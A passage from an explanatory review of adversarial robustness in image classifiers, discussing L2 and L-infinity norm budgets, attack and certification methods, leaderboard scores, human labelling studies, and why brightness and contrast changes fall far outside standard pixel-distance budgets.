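Only the L2 norm of δ appears in this expression, so two noise patterns with the same L2 size are equally likely. When δ has thousands of values, its L2 size is almost always close to σ√d. Noise with σ = 0.009 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of about 0.5 and resembles a random draw from the surface of the L2 ball. Siedel and colleagues point out this similarity, and randomized smoothing, a method that certifies classifiers by adding Gaussian noise, relies on it. However, the similarity applies only to random noise, which rarely produces the harmful perturbations that an attacker looks for.

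### What both norms make easy

Both norms are quick to compute, since a program only has to go through the pixel values once. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) point out in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* that a search for adversarial examples may run the network thousands of times, and that a person can't judge how similar two images are at every step. Researchers use a norm in place of that judgement.

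An image is also easy to move back into the ball after an attack step takes it outside. For L-infinity, the program lowers every entry of δ above ε to ε and raises every entry below −ε to −ε. For L2, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens the perturbation to length ε without changing its direction. Each rule gives the closest point in the ball, called the projection. Limiting the pixel values to between 0 and 1 afterwards can't take the image out of the ball again, because it only moves values towards the original.

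The search from robust training, called projected gradient descent, is also the standard attack. For L-infinity, each round is:

x′ ← projection of (x′ + α × sign of the gradient of the loss)

Here α is the step size. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of 2 levels each and a budget of 8 levels. Without the projection, these steps could move a pixel value by 14 levels.

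They also checked whether this search gets stuck in poor solutions. For each of several images, they started it from 100,000 random points in the ball, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Stronger attacks have since lowered many published scores, but usually by refining the same search.

The simple geometry also helps with proofs. Finding the exact robust accuracy for a norm ball is NP-hard even for very small networks, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but researchers can often prove a weaker bound. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) builds a network from units that each output the L-infinity distance between their input and a stored list of numbers, plus a constant. If the input moves by at most ε, this distance changes by at most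 ε, by the triangle inequality. The same limit then holds for every later layer, including the final scores. At worst, the leading score falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε, so if the gap between them is more than 2ε, no perturbation in the ball can change the label.

Finally, a norm and a maximum distance define the test completely. Two laboratories that both use L-infinity with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 test the same set of images, without having to agree on what counts as fog or how dark dusk is.

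### What the formulas leave out

The norms are simple because they leave out most of what is in a picture, including the positions of the pixels. Shuffling the entries of δ among the pixels changes neither norm, so a compact mark has the same L2 and L-infinity norms as the same changes scattered over the whole image.

The formulas also don't measure how pixels change together, because they use only the size of each change and not its sign. Adding 8/255 to every value makes the picture slightly brighter, while adding it to a random half of the values and subtracting it from the rest produces faint grain. Both changes have an L2 size of 1.74 and an L-infinity size of 0.031. A brightness change that is easy to notice usually far exceeds both of the standard limits, even though it applies the same rule to every pixel.

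The formulas contain δ but not the image x, so the distance doesn't depend on the object in the image. A perturbation over a frog's eye has the same size as an identical one over a leaf in the background. Muthukumar and colleagues similarly object that, under a norm, the seriousness of a perturbation doesn't depend on its direction, the image it starts from or the classification task.

Each norm also has its own weakness. An L2 budget allows concentrated changes. With a budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can change one colour value by half its full range, or all three values of a pixel by 74 levels each. Spread over a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, the same budget allows 18 levels per value. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out all of these changes but allows a faint change to every value at once, in any of a huge number of patterns. L-infinity also counts a change of 9 levels to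 a single colour value as larger than a change of 8 levels to all 3,072.

Because the balls are so different, a score for one norm may not carry over to the other. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes a single norm as inadequate for judging robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) runs L1 and L2 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from an L-infinity leaderboard to look for failures that the L-infinity score alone would miss. Using more norms covers more kinds of pixel-by-pixel changes, but none of them accounts for where the pixels are.

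Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they declined to say which norm was best. Sharif and colleagues later found in studies with people that two images can look different even when the norm of the difference between them is small.

### The usual budgets and the current scores

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers. It uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. It takes these budgets from earlier papers and describes them as small enough that the true label should stay the same.

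The 8/255 budget goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, who in 2017 published the code for their networks and challenged others to break the networks. Researchers commonly tested new attacks on those networks, which kept the budget in use. Siedel and colleagues note that researchers have linked 8/255 to the point at which people start to notice a change, but that an exact threshold is hard to justify.

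The budget has a clear upper limit because an attacker who can move every value by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues point out. Below that limit, the choice is largely a convention. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 to show how accuracy declines, and notes that most work reports only one. Two 2026 papers still follow the convention. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* uses 8/255 by default, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* uses 4/255 for ImageNet.

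L2 budgets vary much more for larger photographs, so an L2 result on large images means little without its budget. *Generalist++* (2025) uses 64/255, or about 0.25, on ImageNet. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) trains on other photographs at 224 by 224 pixels with budgets of 4, 8 and 12. Spread evenly over an image of that size, a budget of 0.25 changes each value by about a sixth of a level, and a budget of 12 changes each value by nearly eight levels. A budget of 12 would also let an attacker turn 48 black pixels white.

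RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed on. Three use gradients. The fourth uses only the network's outputs, so it can still work when the gradients are misleading. The RobustBench leaderboard excludes some kinds of classifier that are hard to test this way, such as those whose answers are partly random. It also lists any lower accuracy measured with another attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all classifiers without robust training to below 10% accuracy.

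Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's classifiers with the best ordinary ones. These were the top results in July 2026:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Best ordinary classifier on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
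| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All four come from one method, MeanSparse, published in 2024, and Bunzel found no newer entries on the leaderboard. The best score for CIFAR-10 with L-infinity rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 66.56% in 2021. The 2017 figure came from a weaker attack, so the real improvement is probably a little larger. Muthukumar and colleagues say that progress has since levelled off. The best classifier still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker can change each value by up to 8 levels.

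The L2 score for CIFAR-10 is 12 points higher than the L-infinity score, but this gap depends on the two budgets and doesn't mean that L2 robustness is easier in general. If a classifier's output is a linear function of the pixel values with weights w₁, …, w_d, an L2 budget of ε allows the output to change by at most ε × √(w₁² + … + w_d²). When all the weights have the same size, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows 3.5 times as large a change as an L2 budget of 0.5, but when only one pixel value affects the output, the L2 budget allows a change 16 times as large.

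## Whether a small distance guarantees the same appearance

A norm ball is a reasonable set of corrupted images only if the images inside it still show the same thing. Sharif and colleagues divide this requirement into two conditions. A distance limit is sufficient for similarity if every image within it looks like the original. If some don't, a test may mark a classifier wrong for giving the same answer as people. The limit is necessary if every image that looks like the original is within it. Otherwise, a classifier can pass the test and still fail on images that people recognise easily.

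An image can exceed the usual distance limits and still look much the same as the original. Sharif and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 photographs of a dog and a horse that look much the same after a slight rotation and shift, but end up at least 15.83 from the originals in L2 and 0.87 in L-infinity, roughly 30 times the usual limits. Raising the limits that far would not help, since an L-infinity limit of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn every picture grey. It is harder to tell whether images within the usual limits always look the same as the originals, because that depends on what people see.

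### What people see at a fixed distance

Sharif and colleagues showed the original image to some people and the changed version to others, and asked both groups to name the object. They did not ask how similar the two images looked, because images can be similar in many ways. The images are certainly not alike if the groups disagree, and probably alike if they agree, though the change may still be visible. Asking people to name the object is the right way to judge the definition, because robust accuracy depends only on the label.

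In total, 399 participants took part in three experiments, one for each norm. Each experiment had three groups. The first saw original images, and the second saw ordinary adversarial images, made to fool a network. The third saw images at about the same distance from the originals that were meant to mislead people as well. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

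For the photographs, both kinds of altered image came from attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The difference was that Sharif and colleagues steered one attack towards high SSIM, a score of how similar two images look, and the other towards low SSIM. For the digits, a member of the team made the misleading versions by hand in a photo editor. These were the shares of correct answers:

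| Images | Distance from the original | Originals | Ordinary adversarial images | Images built to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0, just under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L2 experiment, both sets of altered images were at a distance of exactly 6 from the originals, yet people did almost as well as usual on one set and much worse on the other. People who misread the digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals (4.19 against 4.47), so the edits had turned one digit into another. With the misleading photographs, however, average confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many were unclear rather than convincing pictures of something else.

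Together with the rotated dog and horse, these results rule out a single L2 or L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 that is both necessary and sufficient for an image to keep the same appearance. Any L2 budget that includes the rotated photographs also includes images at a distance of 6 that people often misread. Similarly, any L-infinity budget that includes the rotated photographs, at a distance of 0.87, also includes images at 0.1 that people often misread.

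These results do not establish that the usual budgets are too large, because the distances tested were much larger. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about 3 times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 by trial because they found no accepted limit in earlier work, and they acknowledge that smaller budgets might be sufficient. They add that attacks might then fail to find adversarial examples, but at 8/255 attacks still fool even the best classifiers on many images.

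### Digits that change inside the ball

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for label changes within an L-infinity distance of 0.3, the limit for which Mądry and colleagues had trained their digit network. For a test digit such as a 1, Jacobsen and colleagues searched the training set, without using a network, for a similar digit of another class, such as a 7. They allowed small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved every pixel of the 1 towards the 7 by up to 0.3.

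Forty people labelled 100 altered images of digits, mixed with unaltered ones. For 21 of the altered images, the most common answer was a new digit. At least 70% of labellers chose the new digit for 14 of the altered images and the original digit for 74.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the experiment to a budget of 0.4 and added 50 digits that one of the team altered by hand:

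| L-infinity budget | Label changed, automatic method | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The jump for the handmade images probably occurs because nearly all pixels in these digits are close to 0 or 1. At a budget of 0.3, the original ink can fade only to 0.7 and a new stroke can reach only 0.3, so the original digit still stands out. At 0.4, the ink can fade to 0.6 and a new stroke can reach 0.4, which makes it much easier to make one digit look like another.

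All the changes at 0.3 are also smaller than 0.369, which is half the smallest distance Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST images of different classes. They measured only digits in the dataset, which are centred and straightened. A slightly tilted 7 can be closer to a given 1 than any 7 in the training set is, and an image partway between the two may not resemble anything in the dataset.

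A correct proof that a classifier's answer stays the same inside the ball can still mislead, because the correct label may change there. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered digits at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the certificate, but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

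Both papers argue that robust training makes this problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often about digits whose label had changed. Their comparison with ordinary networks at 0.3 is less reliable because it uses only 21 images. Their ordinary network agreed with people on a third of these images, and the robust network trained at 0.3 agreed on none. In the earlier paper, the ordinary network also agreed with people on none.

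Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore such changes and still do well on the test set because it relies on properties that happen to predict the label in a tidy dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and a change of 0.4 barely affects it, but that number has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

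### Photographs at and near the usual budgets

Digits are unusual because a few strokes can turn one into another. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on CIFAR-10 photographs attacked at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. They trained a network whose robust accuracy of 73.71% was a record at the time, and collected the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong. Three members of the team labelled these images and then the clean versions.

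The three people were right about 64% of the time on the attacked images, around 25% lower than on the clean ones. If we assume they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the attacked images. They called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues describe these images as clear pictures of the wrong class. In the rest, the original object was no longer recognisable.

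Three raters from the research team are a small and unrepresentative group, and the 7% could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the criterion doesn't take the clean versions into account. The raters misread more than a tenth of those, so some of the 727 photographs were probably unclear before the attack. The figure may instead be too low, since the attack was designed to fool a network, and one designed to fool people might change how they label other photographs.

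Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how robust accuracy would grow with larger networks and more training data. They predict that it will level off near 90%, close to their estimate for people, and take this as a sign that images with the wrong label explain the limit. The agreement gives this explanation some support, but the human estimate is based on images made to attack one particular network, so it isn't a general upper limit.

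*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, which found little confusion among people at similar limits on the size of the change. People had unlimited time to choose which of two versions of the same photograph looked more like, say, a cat. An attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version pushed towards the named class 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time.

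This preference grew with the budget, but people asked only to name the object made few errors even at 16 levels, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. At 32 levels, people who had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs were wrong 13.5% of the time. When the same perturbations were turned upside down, which mostly removes their effect on networks, the error rate was 8.9%.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Veerabadran and colleagues used photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, 64 times as many as in CIFAR-10 images, which leaves much more of the object to recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues looked only at images that had already fooled a very robust network.

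The network used to make a perturbation strongly affects whether people still recognise the image. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using L2 budgets on images of 224 by 224 pixels. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from nine kinds of animal. Perturbations of size 30 had little effect when made with an ordinary network, but when they were made with a robustly trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. Random perturbations of this size don't stop people from recognising objects, so testing people on random noise would have missed the problem.

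Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people toward seeing a particular animal. At a budget of 30, people named the intended animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. A plausible explanation is that robust training stops a network from relying on faint patterns that people ignore, so an attack on the network has to change features that people use too.

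A budget of 30 is ten times the budget used to train that network, and corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel value. The effect was much weaker at smaller budgets. People chose the intended animal more than 10% of the time only when the budget was about 9 or more, which corresponds to a typical change of about 6 levels.

An L2 limit also allows large changes to a few pixels, which matter when the object is small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19, and showed that random noise at the same distance was imperceptible. If replacing an object changes each of a pixel's three color values by about 0.5, a limit of 19 allows changes to about 480 pixels, or a 22 by 22 patch. A limit of 3 allows changes to only 12 pixels, too few to replace most objects.

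For photographs, the usual budgets seem small enough to keep an image looking the same in most cases, but not all. The clearest exceptions are in CIFAR-10, where the images are tiny and the L-infinity budget is relatively large.

### The norm ball as a minimum requirement

A good reply to much of this criticism is that a norm ball can serve as a minimum requirement, a set of changes so small that no competent classifier should be affected by them. It doesn't have to contain every image that looks like the original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticize how researchers use norm balls, but they explain the appeal of this idea. If changes below a certain size never alter the class, a program can test a classifier without anyone labelling the corrupted images. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his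 co-authors meant this setup as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems.

For a minimum requirement, a small distance must guarantee the same appearance, but images that look the same need not be a small distance apart. The rotated dog is no objection, because the test doesn't cover rotation. A classifier that fails inside the ball has a real fault, but passing doesn't rule out other faults. Jacobsen and colleagues accept this much, calling robustness under a norm "a useful benchmark task".

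A change in the correct label inside the ball can undermine a minimum requirement. The budget has to be smaller than the smallest change that gives the image a new correct label, and this limit differs from image to image. Researchers could lower the budget for every image, but that would make the test easier even on photographs whose correct labels would not have changed under the original budget. Sharif and colleagues mention setting a separate budget for each image, but doing this for a large dataset would require an automatic method for finding the limits.

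Bartoldson and colleagues instead removed the 727 invalid images, which raised their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network was still about 17 points behind people. Attacking a different network would produce different images, so researchers would need to check again which ones to remove.

Replacing the norm with a distance that always agrees with people about labels would be as hard as solving the classification problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for any image x, every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. With such a distance, ten labelled photographs, one from each class, would be enough to classify all of CIFAR-10 perfectly, because the photograph closest to any image would always have the right label.

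The other difficulty is that training for the minimum requirement can affect a network's predictions outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues found that digit networks trained with a budget of 0.2 were worse than an ordinary network at detecting changes of 0.3 or more that altered the correct label, even though the requirement may have been reasonable at 0.2. This evidence comes from digits, and the effect may not be as strong for photographs.

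### Attackers who are not limited to the ball

Gilmer and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even if every label in the ball were correct. Many papers present robustness to small perturbations as a security measure, so they asked what real attackers can do. Some attackers have to preserve the content of a particular image or video, some only have to avoid looking suspicious, and some can submit anything they like. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example.

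Someone illegally streaming a boxing match wants to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but doesn't need to hide the changes from viewers, who will put up with cropping or a large border as long as they can follow the fight. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A subtle change may help an attacker avoid discovery for longer, but if it fails, the attacker can usually still make a visible one. Borji adds that at large scale, often nobody checks the inputs.

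Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' digit network, which was the best available defence against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digit and the pixels around it alone. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. They could also make the network misclassify an image by drawing a single random line across it, usually within about six tries and without any knowledge of the network.

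The minimum-requirement defence answers this objection for research that compares training methods or studies why networks are fragile, provided the allowed distance is small enough to preserve the labels. It also works for a narrow security claim about an attacker who must start from a given image and make no visible change. For a broader claim that a system is secure, Gilmer and colleagues are right that someone has to show why the attacker would stay inside the ball. Claims about corruption without an attacker need the same kind of justification, since a photograph taken at dusk can be more than 8/255 away from one taken at noon.

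Robust training can even help an attacker who doesn't alter any images. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. In Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10, the most robust classifier under L-infinity misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, while the best ordinary one misclassifies 0.5%. The attacker would need about 16 tries on average against the robust classifier and 200 against the ordinary one.

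Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with his colleagues about how much this matters. He thinks the number of errors usually matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. He suggests choosing a classifier by estimating how often it will face an attack. In one example in the paper, a robustly trained model was the better choice only if attackers using small perturbations were present at least 7.1% of the time. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures give a threshold of about 7% if we assume that the ordinary classifier fails on every attacked image. Both calculations assume that the attacker stays within the budget.

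## Why brightness and contrast changes are far away in pixel distance

Slightly brightening a photograph changes every pixel value, and L2 distance adds up all of those changes, so the distance can be large even if people barely notice the difference. We can calculate this distance from the formulas that programs use to adjust brightness and contrast.

### The formulas

A brightness shift adds the same number b to every pixel value:

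x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b

Contrast scaling takes the mean m of the pixel values and multiplies each value's difference from it by a factor c:

x′ᵢ = m + c(xᵢ − m)

If c is below 1, the values move towards the mean and the picture looks flatter. At c = 0, the whole picture is a uniform grey. If c is above 1, light areas become lighter and dark areas become darker.

Papers write these formulas slightly differently. Mohapatra and colleagues combine the two changes as (1 + ε_c)x + ε_b, while *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses e^k(x + b). Both multiply the pixel value rather than its difference from the mean, so raising the contrast also raises the average brightness. This matters little if the brightness setting can vary freely, because shifting it can restore the original mean.

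Shifting pixel values, or scaling contrast by a positive c, keeps them in the same order. A shift leaves the difference between neighbouring values unchanged, and scaling multiplies it by c. An edge is a place where neighbouring values differ sharply, so every edge stays where it was, and the sharpest edge is still the sharpest. A negative c also leaves the edges in place, but it swaps light and dark, as in a photographic negative. Hosseini and Poovendran note that people find negatives harder to recognise than pictures with shifted colours, so keeping the edges in place is not enough to keep a picture as easy to recognise.

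A colour image can be brightened in several ways. The machine-learning library yamle contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. To change brightness, this code converts the image to HSV, which describes each colour by its hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. It then adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value, depending on the severity level, and converts the image back. Adding 0.1 changes a brown pixel from (0.6, 0.3, 0.15) to (0.7, 0.35, 0.175), so all three numbers rise in the same proportion. Hosseini and Poovendran did not change the value in their attack because they believed it held the structure of the object.

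Mohapatra and colleagues also use HSL, which replaces value with lightness. A lightness of 1 makes any colour white, whereas a pure red at the maximum value is still pure red.

Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power, x′ = x^γ. The image library imgaug includes it among its contrast adjustments, although it changes brightness too. Gamma correction keeps the order of the values and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, but it affects contrast differently in dark and light areas. With γ = 0.5, the dark values 0.04 and 0.09 become 0.2 and 0.3, which doubles the difference between them. The light values 0.81 and 1 become 0.9 and 1, which nearly halves their difference.

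### Clipping and rounding

Shifts and contrast increases can push values outside the range from 0 to 1. The full formula that Mohapatra and colleagues use therefore includes clipping:

x′ = min(max((1 + ε_c)x + ε_b, 0), 1)

When clipping merges pale areas at 1, any edge between them is permanently lost. Without clipping, we could undo any shift by subtracting b.

Lowering the contrast never causes clipping, because it only moves values towards the mean, but rounding can also make different values identical. In yamle's copy of the ImageNet-C code, the contrast factor for large images falls from 0.4 at the mildest level to 0.05 at the most severe. A factor of 0.05 reduces the 256 levels of an ordinary image file to about 13, so roughly 20 neighbouring levels become one when the program saves the image.

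### Calculating the distances

Ignoring clipping, every entry of the perturbation for a brightness shift is b. The largest entry is therefore b in size, and the sum of squares is d × b²:

L-infinity: |b|

L2: |b|√d

For contrast scaling, each entry is m + c(xᵢ − m) − xᵢ, which simplifies to (c − 1)(xᵢ − m). The average of (xᵢ − m)² over the image is the square of the standard deviation s, which measures how widely the pixel values spread around their mean. This gives:

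L-infinity: |1 − c| × the largest difference from the mean

L2: |1 − c| × s√d

The table uses √d = 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. For contrast changes, it uses two assumed values, a standard deviation of 0.25 and a maximum deviation from the mean of 0.55, which are plausible for a photograph with a full range of tones.

| Change | L-infinity | L2 on CIFAR-10 | L2 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
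| Brightness shift of 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 19.4 |
| Brightness shift of 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 38.8 |
| Contrast factor of 0.75 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 24.2 |
| Contrast factor of 0.4 | 0.33 | 8.3 | 58.2 |

The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 0.031 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, so all four changes exceed both. A brightness shift of 0.1 is about 3 times the L-infinity budget and 11 times the L2 budget. The L2 budget allows a brightness shift of 2.3 levels out of 255, or a contrast change of about 3.6% in either direction.

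The milder rows are close to standard test settings. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, yamle's mildest brightness level adds 0.05 and its mildest contrast factor is 0.75. The code adds the 0.05 in HSV, so the red, green and blue values don't all rise by the full amount. But at least one value in each pixel does unless it clips, so the L2 distance is between 1.6 and 2.8, still well over the budget.

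A photographer would consider these changes small. Ordinary image files store values roughly proportional to the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so a given percentage fall in light lowers the stored values by a smaller percentage. Lowering the exposure by a third of a stop, usually the smallest step on a camera's dial, cuts the light by about 21% and lowers the stored value of a white area by about 0.1, which is three times the L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10. A 7% fall in light is enough to reach that budget, and a fall of a little over 3% is enough to reach ImageNet's 4/255. Real cameras process their images in more complicated ways, so these figures are approximate.

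When brightness and contrast change together, the L2 norm combines them as the two sides of a right-angled triangle. This is because the differences from the mean add up to zero, which makes the two perturbations perpendicular. In fact, any perturbation is the sum of a uniform shift, a contrast change and a remainder r that is perpendicular to both:

‖δ‖₂² = d × b² + d × (1 − c)²s² + ‖r‖₂²

With b = 0.1, c = 0.4 and no remainder, the distance on CIFAR-10 is 10.0. The formula weights the three parts equally, although a remainder of the same size can damage a picture far more than the shift or the contrast change.

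### Why a larger budget doesn't help

An L-infinity budget must be at least 0.1 to include a photograph whose brightness is shifted by 0.1. Sharif and colleagues made CIFAR-10 images at the same distance that people named correctly only 36% of the time, so no L-infinity budget can include the brighter photograph and exclude those images.

In L2, the shift of 0.10 has a distance of 5.5, and the photographs that people named correctly 57% of the time have a distance of 6. A budget of 5.8 would allow the shift and exclude the photographs, but it would be of little use. A shift of 0.11 exceeds 6, and people would hardly see the difference between it and a shift of 0.10. There is also no reason to think that misleading images begin exactly at 6.

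The two kinds of image are in different directions from the original. A uniform shift can move a photograph a long way in pixel distance before anyone would change its label, but a much smaller change is enough if it is chosen to mislead people. A norm ball sets the same distance limit in both directions, which is the difficulty that Muthukumar and colleagues illustrated with the rose hip.

Li and colleagues conclude that guarantees based on norms cannot cover brightness and contrast changes. Brightness and contrast are only two settings, so all their combinations for one CIFAR-10 photograph form a two-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A ball large enough to contain a useful part of that surface also contains an enormous number of images that differ from the photograph in ways unrelated to lighting.

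### Images with equal error and unequal quality

Engineers who work on image compression met this problem long before anyone studied adversarial examples. They commonly judged a compressed picture by its mean squared error, which ranks changes to images of the same size in the same order as L2. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, took a grey photograph of Einstein and altered it in several ways, adjusting the strength of each so that the errors were nearly equal. They also gave each result's score on SSIM, where 1 means identical:

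| Change to the photograph | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightness shift | 309 | 0.987 |
| Contrast stretch | 306 | 0.928 |
| Impulse noise | 313 | 0.730 |
| Blur | 308 | 0.641 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 |
| Gaussian noise | 309 | 0.576 |

Shifting every pixel by 17.6 levels produces a mean squared error of 309. The shifted picture looks like a slightly different print of the same photograph, while the heavily compressed and noisy versions are visibly damaged. Moving the photograph slightly sideways hardly reduced its visible quality but produced an error of over 870, almost three times as large.

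The SSIM scores are weaker evidence than the pictures, because Wang and Bovik helped to develop SSIM and designed it to penalise changes in brightness and contrast only lightly. The demonstration is also about image quality, not labels, since Einstein is recognisable in every version. It shows that images at the same L2 distance from the original can differ in visible damage, but evidence that people label images differently at equal distances has to come from experiments such as those by Sharif and colleagues.

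Wang and Bovik also tested the role of the signs of the pixel changes, which don't affect the norms. They added 20 levels to every pixel in one copy of a picture, and randomly added or subtracted 20 levels at each pixel in another. The mean squared error is 400 in both cases, but the SSIM score is 0.982 for the brighter copy and 0.403 for the grainy one. In the three-part formula, the first perturbation is all uniform shift and the second is nearly all remainder.

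In another demonstration, the same error pattern was added to two photographs. The pattern was perfectly correlated with the first photograph, so adding it had much the same effect as changing the contrast. The second photograph looked far more distorted because the pattern was unrelated to its contents, even though the norms of the error were the same in both cases.

### Why people see the same object

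The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface is the amount falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. When a cloud covers the sun, less light falls on the whole scene, but each surface still reflects the same share. The ratio between the light from a stop sign's white letters and the light from its red background therefore hardly changes, and a visual system that relies on such ratios can recognise the sign in sun or shade.

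Human vision largely compensates for changes in brightness. Black ink in sunlight can send more light to the eye than white paper does indoors, but the ink still looks black and the paper white. This is partly because the eye adapts to the recent level of light: the pupil changes size, and the cells of the retina become more or less sensitive. The visual system also compares each surface with those nearby. This comparison is immediate, so it helps with photographs on a screen, where the eye has no time to adapt to each one.

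According to Weber's law, the smallest change in light that people can notice is roughly a constant fraction of the light already there, often 1% or 2% in good conditions. Doubling the light on two surfaces doubles both the difference in the light they reflect and the smallest difference people can notice, so the surfaces remain about as easy to tell apart. The law fails in very dim light.

Strictly, this reasoning applies to multiplying the light, which a uniform shift in pixel values only roughly imitates. The shift is closer to adding stray light or haze, which lowers the ratios between pixel values, especially in dark areas. A shift of 0.1 takes two dark pixels from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.20, so the second is only a third larger than the first instead of twice as large. Two pale pixels at 0.70 and 0.80 keep almost the same ratio. A shift is therefore more likely to hide detail in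 shadows than in bright areas, at least until clipping begins.

Contrast sensitivity, which measures how faint a pattern people can still see, depends on how fine the pattern is. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width and less sensitive to very broad or very fine ones. A uniform shift in brightness adds no pattern for people to detect. Lowering the contrast weakens existing patterns, but most edges in an ordinary photograph are far stronger than the faintest ones people can see. When c is 0.4, an edge between 0.4 and 0.6 still has a difference of 0.08, or 20 levels. When c is 0.05, ImageNet-C's most severe setting, the difference is 2.5 levels, which is close to the limit of what people can see.

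Unlike a change in brightness or contrast, noise adds edges that were never in the scene. Wang and Bovik show that the same noise is obvious on a smooth cheek but almost invisible on a busy texture, an effect called masking. The L2 and L-infinity distances are the same in both cases.

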